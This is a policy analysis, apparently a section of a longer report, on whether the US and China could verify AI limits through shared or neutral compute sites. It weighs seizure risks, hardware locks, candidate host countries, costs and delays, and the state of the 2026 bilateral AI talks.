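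A neutral host that seized the site would have three times as much compute as either owner had left. It might lack the engineers to use it well, but it could offer the chips to one of the owners in return for money or protection. That owner would then have 1.6 to the other's 0.4, the same as if it had hosted the site and seized it.

The danger of seizure depends on how much compute the states move. Suppose two states each have one unit of compute and move a share *s* of it to the site. If one of them seizes the site, it will have 1 + *s* and the other will have 1 − *s*. If a neutral host seizes it, the host will have 2*s* and each state will have 1 − *s*. The host would therefore have more than either state if *s* were above one-third, but at 10 percent it would have only 0.2 to each state's 0.9. Small transfers are therefore fairly safe, but they leave each state with enough chips at home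 for secret training.

Owners that contribute different numbers of chips face different risks from seizure. In the earlier example, the United States had 10 million chips and China 2 million. If each moved 60 percent of its chips to the site, the site would hold 7.2 million. If China seized them, it would have 8 million chips to the United States' 4 million, going from one-fifth as many to twice as many. If the United States seized them, it would have 11.2 million to China's 800,000. Neither government would likely accept a site on the other's soil.

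A seizure would at first be worth less than these counts suggest. The host state would need power, software, engineers and spare parts, some of them from the companies whose chips it had seized. But the chips could stay useful for years, which might be long enough to solve those problems.

Disabling everything leaves the two states equal but slows both. A training run that takes 100 days with a full unit would take 250 days with 0.4 units. The delay would shrink as the states bought new chips and found better training methods. If methods became six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, 0.4 units would do the work of today's full unit after about six months. At the 50 percent yearly improvement that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, this would take more than two years.

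### How much power a neutral host gains

Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral data center that only runs checks gives its host little diplomatic or military power, apart from the risk to the information inside. This is mostly right. In the earlier example, a monthly check on a cluster of 100,000 chips needed only 180, so a host that seized them would have 0.18 percent as many chips as the cluster. Even the stricter check needed only 9,000.

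Such a host could still cause trouble by closing the facility, especially if finished models had to pass a check before their owners could use them. Harack and colleagues recommend using several facilities, which would keep any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its own.

The claim doesn't apply to training sites, where the host could end up with 1.2 units to each owner's 0.4. The host might never need to seize the sites, because the owners would know that it could. Brookings warns that countries hosting a large part of America's AI infrastructure could gain leverage in diplomatic disputes, and that the cost of relocating would make this hard to undo.

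Putting compute at risk is meant to discourage states from leaving the agreement, but it deters cheating only if the cheater loses its chips. If a neutral host seized the chips, it would punish both owners, even if neither had broken the agreement.

### Several hosts

Dividing the site among several countries would reduce how much any one of them could seize. With four neutral hosts, each would hold 0.3 units, less than the 0.4 that each owner kept at home. If one host seized its share and the other sites kept running, each owner would still have 0.85 units. With three hosts, each would hold 0.4 units, as much as each owner kept at home.

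More sites would need more guards and inspectors, which would cancel some of the savings from bringing chips together. The hosts would also have to be politically independent of one another, since four members of the same alliance might act together.

The rivals could instead each host half of the shared compute. Each would then have 0.6 units on its own soil, half of it belonging to the other. If A seized the compute it hosted, B could do the same, and both would end up with a full unit. The threat of retaliation would discourage seizure, but either state could leave the agreement without losing any compute, so this arrangement would do little to prevent breakout.

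### Joint locks

The owners could instead use the chip licenses described earlier to make the chips useless to whoever seized them. If each license needed the consent of both A and B, a state that seized the site could use the chips only until the current licenses expired, after which it would be back to 0.4.

Harack and colleagues describe how several parties could each hold part of the key. If five parties had to agree unanimously, any of them could block a license, and an attacker who destroyed one part could stop all future licenses. If any three of the five could approve a license, the system would survive the loss of two parts, but three holders could overrule the others. Neither rival would want the other to form such a majority with two smaller countries.

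Locks that need both rivals' consent to open avoid this problem, but they let each rival stop the other's training, perhaps to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The locks also have to resist a government that has the chips and plenty of time. Harack and colleagues think that simple locks on racks or pods might be easy to bypass, while mature locks inside the chips might be extremely difficult to bypass. Joint locks, like a remote off switch, would bring back the need to trust the hardware.

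### A right to wipe or destroy

The bluntest remedy is to let each side wipe or destroy the equipment. Wiping would protect the secrets but leave whoever seized the equipment with working chips, so preventing the 1.6 to 0.4 outcome would require permanently disabling them.

The owners might have very little time to destroy their equipment before a host seized it. When the crowd entered the American embassy in Tehran, staff were still shredding documents, and Iranians later pieced many of them back together. A host planning to seize a data center could first cut its communications, so a remote command to destroy the equipment might never arrive. The owners could design the equipment to destroy itself whenever it lost contact, but then a damaged cable might trigger it.

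Even rare false alarms would be expensive. If each owner's system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18 percent. At $30,000 per chip, a false alarm would cost the site with 7.2 million chips $216 billion in hardware.

An owner could also abuse the right to destroy the shared site. Suppose A had secretly kept another 0.3 units at home. By destroying the site, A could turn a balance of 1.3 to 1.0 into one of 0.7 to 0.4, and claim that it feared an attack. Even without hidden chips, a government willing to accept the loss could threaten to destroy the site to win concessions.

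A two-key system, which requires both owners to approve, would prevent most false alarms and abuse. It would work poorly if owner A hosted the site, because A would withhold approval while its soldiers seized the building. The system makes more sense at a neutral site, where both owners would usually want to keep the chips from the host, but it would fail if the host had secretly agreed to give the chips to one of them.

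The agreement should also give a state that wants to leave a way to do so without force. The owners could give notice and remove their chips in matched batches. If each had 600,000 chips at the site in racks of 72, each would have about 8,300 racks. Removing 50 racks a day each would take more than five months, which would give the other side time to prepare. But a guaranteed right to take the chips home would also mean that a state loses less by leaving.

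### The American campus in Abu Dhabi

The leading current example of strategic compute on foreign soil is a partnership between friendly countries. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

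The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, controls G42. Verdict, a business news site, reported that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes close coordination with the US government. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's data center directory, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If so, a UAE company already owns the hardware, and in a dispute the UAE would only have to shut the Americans out.

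Washington's main protection is its control over exports. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) notes that this control gave the US government a say over the deal, and that the UAE promised to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on the campus. If the UAE broke the agreement, it could keep the chips it had but might not get more. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) cites a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 advanced chips a year and suggests making future shipments depend on compliance. It favors the partnership but also recommends location trackers for the chips, so having American operators inside the buildings apparently isn't enough reassurance, even with a friendly host.

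Progress by late 2026 was modest compared with the plans. Satellite images from November 2025 showed two partly built data centers. As of November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed no operating capacity. It projected 200 megawatts by December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt around January 2028, equal to about 2 million H100s.

War has changed the plans. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), places the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

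According to Reuters' sources, the UAE will probably build the first phase at its current site, with better protection, and spread the rest around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Public accounts don't make clear who will guard the buildings day to day, but Emirati authorities are planning the air defenses.

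Critics had raised most of these problems in general terms. Brookings warns that a host's laws may compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' interests can differ. It adds that a treaty with the host can't guarantee a data center's physical safety, and that large numbers of cheap drones may overwhelm expensive defenses. Brookings wants governments to decide which work can safely go to which countries, and doesn't conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable.

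Other Gulf projects are continuing too. *Gulf Data Center Projects Move Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the Saudi company Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule.

### Choosing a neutral host

The UAE has money, land and energy, but it is no longer a plausible neutral host. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and Iran has shown that it can hit data centers there. Electricity could also become a problem. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

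A neutral verification facility would be much easier to place. At about a kilowatt per chip, 180 chips would need less power than a large office building, and the owners could put them underground. Almost any country could supply the electricity, so governments could choose a host mainly on political grounds.

A training site with a million chips would need about a gigawatt, roughly 15 percent of Singapore's average electricity demand. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore partly for its good relations with both rivals, but the country has little spare land and paused new data centers for several years because of their power use. Singapore would suit a verification facility better than a training site.

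Switzerland has a similar amount of power and long experience with international organizations, but its neutrality is less secure than it looks. It adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, after which Russia stopped accepting it as a neutral mediator. China might expect Switzerland to sanction it too in a crisis over Taiwan. Norway has more electricity, mostly from hydropower, but belongs to NATO. Iceland is also a NATO member, and a gigawatt would be nearly half of its current electricity demand.

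Brazil may be the best candidate for a large site. A one-gigawatt site would add less than 2 percent to its electricity demand, and the country is far from both the United States and China and trades heavily with both. But it belongs to BRICS with China, which might worry Washington, and a future government could move closer to either side. Kazakhstan has hosted the international fuel bank, but its long border with China would give Beijing a military advantage in any struggle over the site.

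A host also needs to defend the site from outsiders, and forces strong enough for that could easily overpower the owners' guards. A weak host would be less able to seize the site, but it would depend on the owners or their allies for protection. Joint ownership might deter some attackers, since anyone who bombed the site would make enemies of both the United States and China. It would do less to deter an attack by either of those two countries.

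## The competitiveness objection: cost, delay and giving up a lead

Even if no host ever seized a shared site, its members would have to pay for it, wait for it and accept its limits. The strongest form of the objection is that everyone would lose, because the leading country would give up its advantage, the country behind would accept a permanent limit, and companies would lose speed and control over their own work. Officials' public objections mostly concern global rules and chip controls, so their views on a shared site largely have to be inferred from these.

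### The American lead

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so it would give up the most by accepting the same limit as everyone else. Suppose American developers could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations and Chinese developers one of 2 × 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ would cut the American run to a tenth of its size and the Chinese run to half, leaving the two equal.

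AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that keeping the US lead in AI is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. If he is right, an agreement that stopped the race now would give up an advantage that China could not soon match.

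A lead also gives a country time to stop and repair its newest model, if it proves dangerous, before a rival has one as good. This is why MacAskill accepts larger training runs. The lead also helps in negotiations, because China has more reason to trade inspections for American restraint while American developers are ahead. But the United States gets these benefits only if it is willing to slow down at some point.

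Some officials object to international control of any kind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). President Trump repeated the objection to global rules in Shenzhen in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). A site run by two governments would give foreign officials a say in American AI training, so Kratsios would presumably object to it too, even though it would not be global governance in the usual sense.

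American voters may care less about speed. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll shows some support for a slower pace, but not necessarily for sharing a compute facility with China.

### A permanent limit for China

An equal cap on each training run would narrow the American lead, but a freeze on the number of chips would preserve it. With the 10 million American and 2 million Chinese chips assumed earlier, a freeze would hold China at one-fifth of the American total while the agreement lasted. Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer the cap, and Washington would have good reason to prefer the freeze.

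Beijing has also long wanted access to American chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American negotiators kept export controls, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen, out of the September talks. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain group, as an exclusive circle that is blockading the supply chain.

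Yet Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced NVIDIA chips they can buy with a license. Bessent attributes this to China building its own chip industry. Beijing may want the right to buy American chips without depending on them. If so, it would be wary of a shared site that needed American spare parts and software updates.

Chinese scholars object mainly to American control of the rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy.

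Dong, who works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), nevertheless supports verification. The article cites Cold War on-site inspections as a model and calls for continuous, independent and jointly designed checks that protect model weights and trade secrets. A neutral verification facility could protect these more easily than a shared training site could.

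Other Chinese writers would keep the most competitive work separate. In the Yicai Global opinion article *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue considers it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in frontier models or advanced chips. Zhang recommends cooperation on safety testing and technical standards, with strict restrictions on chip design and military AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also favors practical cooperation alongside competition.

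Work published in Chinese has similar priorities. The editors' introduction to the Chinese version of Xiao's article says that dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can build technical confidence and help prevent crises. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. The Chinese edition of its June 2026 report has chapters on AI safety, the scope for cooperation, different routes to AGI, military uses and disinformation. None of these five chapters is mainly about inspection or shared compute.

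These are scholars' views, and Beijing might reject inspections that Dong would accept. But they suggest that China's answer could depend as much on who designs the checks as on whether foreigners carry them out.

### Speed and control for companies

The companies' case against shared sites is mostly inferred from how they work. Engineers at a frontier developer change code and equipment every day, and at a shared site some of those changes would need a rival government's approval. Waiting would be expensive. A million chips at $30,000 each cost $30 billion, and if they stay useful for five years, they lose about $16 million in value a day. A dispute that stopped the site for a week would cost about $115 million before counting lost sales.

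The company would also lose some control over whom it could send to the site and when it could remove a finished model. It might tolerate this if its competitors faced the same rules. But if a threshold covered only the largest developers, those just below it would gain an advantage, as would any developer whose government stayed outside the agreement.

Not all disclosure would weaken a company. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them is unlikely to alter the balance between the two countries. This is a good argument for sharing general figures on compute, but not for letting a rival's engineers near the machines.

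Developers have asked for help with verification themselves. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The engineering firm suggests some claims that such tools might check:

- certain chips only run finished models and do no training
- the model running on them is one that has passed agreed tests
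- a training run uses the agreed code and data.

Amodo sells the kind of engineering that the request would fund, so it has a financial interest in the subject. But the request shows that leading people at these companies are willing to consider limits on speed if someone can verify them. Wanting verification tools is a much smaller commitment than moving chips abroad, and Amodo's pilot leaves the chips where they are.

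### Countries left outside

An agreement between the United States and China could let both keep frontier AI while other countries had to give it up. Cai warns against a "closed club" of technological powers and wants the Global South included. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, says instead that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world toward an effective system of governance.

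Cai and the think tank discuss outsiders but do not represent them, and outsiders could reasonably ask what they would receive in return for staying behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided countries in a comparable way, and it promised those without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI would be guaranteed use of the models trained at the shared site.

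Such a guarantee might be hard to believe. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a 2026 American order to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It suggests that the order may have made governments and companies elsewhere more interested in running their own AI, including on open Chinese models that Washington cannot withdraw. Outsiders would also worry about losing access to a shared site if two governments could close it to them.

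Giving outsiders votes would reassure them, but every new member would add people who could leak secrets or block a decision. If outsiders could still train their own models, the two rivals would worry about being overtaken.

### A small facility or a whole campus

A neutral verification facility would be far cheaper than a shared training site. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for NVIDIA's own products. At a kilowatt per chip, a gigawatt supports about a million chips, so each chip costs $50,000 to $60,000 once the building, power and cooling are included. The sizes discussed earlier would then cost roughly this much:

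| Facility | Chips | Power | Cost of chips | Cost of complete facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, basic monthly check | 180 | 0.18 megawatts | $5.4 million | $9–11 million |
| Verification, stricter monthly check | 9,000 | 9 megawatts | $270 million | $450–540 million |
| Shared training site for one frontier run | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $3 billion | $5–6 billion |
| Gigawatt shared training site | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | $30 billion | $50–60 billion |

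These prices don't include SL5 security, two sets of guards or any of the defenses that rivals would need against each other. Even if security multiplied the price of the smallest facility by ten, the facility would cost about $100 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price of a gigawatt campus.

A training site would cost members less than its total price suggests, because they would have bought most of the chips anyway. The extra cost is mainly for premises and security. If members moved a million existing chips, they might spend $15 billion to $25 billion on a new building and other equipment, while their old buildings stood partly empty. It would be cheaper to send newly made chips straight to the shared site and leave existing chips where they are.

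Construction could take from a few months to several years. In 2024 the American developer xAI installed 100,000 chips in an existing factory in Memphis in 122 days, while the Abu Dhabi campus is expected to reach a gigawatt about 32 months after its announcement. A site with two owners would probably take longer to build than either, since both owners would want to examine the building and its equipment. But construction alone would not have to delay training, because each state could keep training at home until the site opened.

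### What six months is worth

Delay costs more when training methods are improving quickly. If they become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they improve by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) in six months. A developer whose methods were six months behind would need 240,000 chips to match what a rival could do with 100,000. The extra 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion.

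The factor depends on the length of the delay and on how fast methods improve. Rahman's assumption of 50 percent a year under a strict agreement gives much smaller losses:

| Delay | Methods improve sixfold a year | Methods improve 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 6 | 1.5 |

A developer waiting for space at a shared site might not fall this far behind, because its researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller machines. It would lose the full factor only if the wait also stopped that research, or if it released each new model six months after an equally capable rival released its own.

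A neutral verification facility causes delay if a model has to pass its check before the owner may use it, but not if it checks records while the owner keeps working. The basic check takes 180 chips one month, and at the sixfold annual rate a month's wait is worth about 16 percent. With 5,400 chips, the facility could do the same work in a day, at a cost of roughly $300 million, which a government worried about its lead might consider worth spending.

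A pause without good verification could be much more expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that verification tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers. Switching off a million chips for six months would waste about $3 billion of their value and interrupt every service that ran on them. A facility that let some of those chips return to permitted work would soon pay for itself.

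### If both countries wait

Supporters of an agreement reply that a delay does no competitive harm if both sides accept it. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If both countries stop for six months and then continue at the same pace, the Americans will still be six months ahead. Wagman (2026) adds, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

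Cheating is the obvious way for this to fail. A country that secretly kept improving its methods during a six-month pause could gain the full factor of 2.4. A shared site would not prevent this unless inspectors also had good evidence about research and hidden chips elsewhere.

Even if nobody cheats, chip factories would keep running during a pause in training, and the American lead in hardware could shrink. Suppose that during a two-year pause the American stock of chips grew from 10 million to 15 million and the Chinese stock from 2 million to 8 million. The United States would go from having five times as many chips as China to having less than twice as many. If it used those two years to tighten chip controls, however, China could fall further behind.

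The follower could also catch up by copying. While the leader's best model stayed the same, the follower could steal it or train a weaker model on its answers, a technique called distillation. A country that had been six months behind might then start the next round with nearly equal models.

Delaying both countries equally would not preserve their lead over other countries. A developer in a third country that was six months behind could catch up during a six-month pause if it kept working. Delay would also hurt some companies more than others. A company with income from other businesses could afford to wait, while one that needed its next model to repay its debts might fail.

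The reply is therefore most convincing for a short pause that covers every serious competitor, and weaker for a permanent shared site, where small differences in chip production or copying could add up over years.

### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China spent much of 2026 talking about AI, but they have announced no terms that include inspection or shared compute. In May, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue after a two-year gap. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

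On September 20, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments formally created the dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

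The announcements had at least become more balanced. Asia Society notes that in May only Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. In September, both governments published nearly identical descriptions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference was the White House's use of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

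EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models. This is the closest they have come to verification, but a government can describe how it tests a model without letting a rival test it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of November 17, the talks due that month had not yet taken place and officials had not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

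Two days later, the presidents met in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither account describes how to check this, and Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons among the hardest to verify.

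Meanwhile, American chip policy moved away from sharing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent through overseas data centers. The controls are unilateral, and AsiaOne's report on them mentions no joint inspection or shared facility.

Such controls would also complicate a shared training site. If Chinese companies trained there on American chips, the site would probably need Washington's permission. China could bring its own chips instead, but each would provide less computing power than an American one. And after Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, Beijing might be especially reluctant to put its own chips where another government could cut off access to them.

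### Who could carry out an agreement

Even if the leaders wanted a shared facility, they would have trouble finding officials to run it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the US and Chinese governments, in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with power. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience in testing models, but it cannot control their release and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. China also lacks a body with clear authority to judge frontier risks.

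One American program comes fairly close to the work of a neutral verification facility. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. This shows that a company will let government experts test a valuable model under strict security. But those experts work for the company's own government, and no Chinese officials take part.

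Asia Society expects the next one to two years to produce a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, not a single arms-control treaty. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, also prefers a modest approach, which *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls "AI safety in parallel". As the name suggests, the countries could each work on safety without combining their projects, so neither would have to give up chips or a lead. However, they would learn less about each other than they could from inspections.

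Researchers from both sides are trying to prepare something more ambitious. The Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, who also wrote a chapter of the CISS report. They draw lessons from earlier cooperation and examine how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, a promise to develop AI safely, which is too vague to verify, could become a promise not to exceed a certain number of operations.

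The paper discusses three complementary kinds of verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. From their names, these seem to mean inspection by people, cryptographic evidence, and checks built into chips or data centers. If so, most of the arrangements described so far combine all three, and a shared site would rely on infrastructure more than the others do. But the paper's summary doesn't recommend a shared site, and says that finding practical arrangements will also require discussion with governments and industry.

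Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Joint research would avoid many of the drawbacks of a shared site, because engineers could test network taps or rerun a small public model on a few dozen chips without moving any frontier training or revealing a company's methods. At $50,000 to $60,000 per chip, a laboratory with 50 chips would cost about $3 million to equip. American export rules might still affect which chips the Chinese engineers could use.
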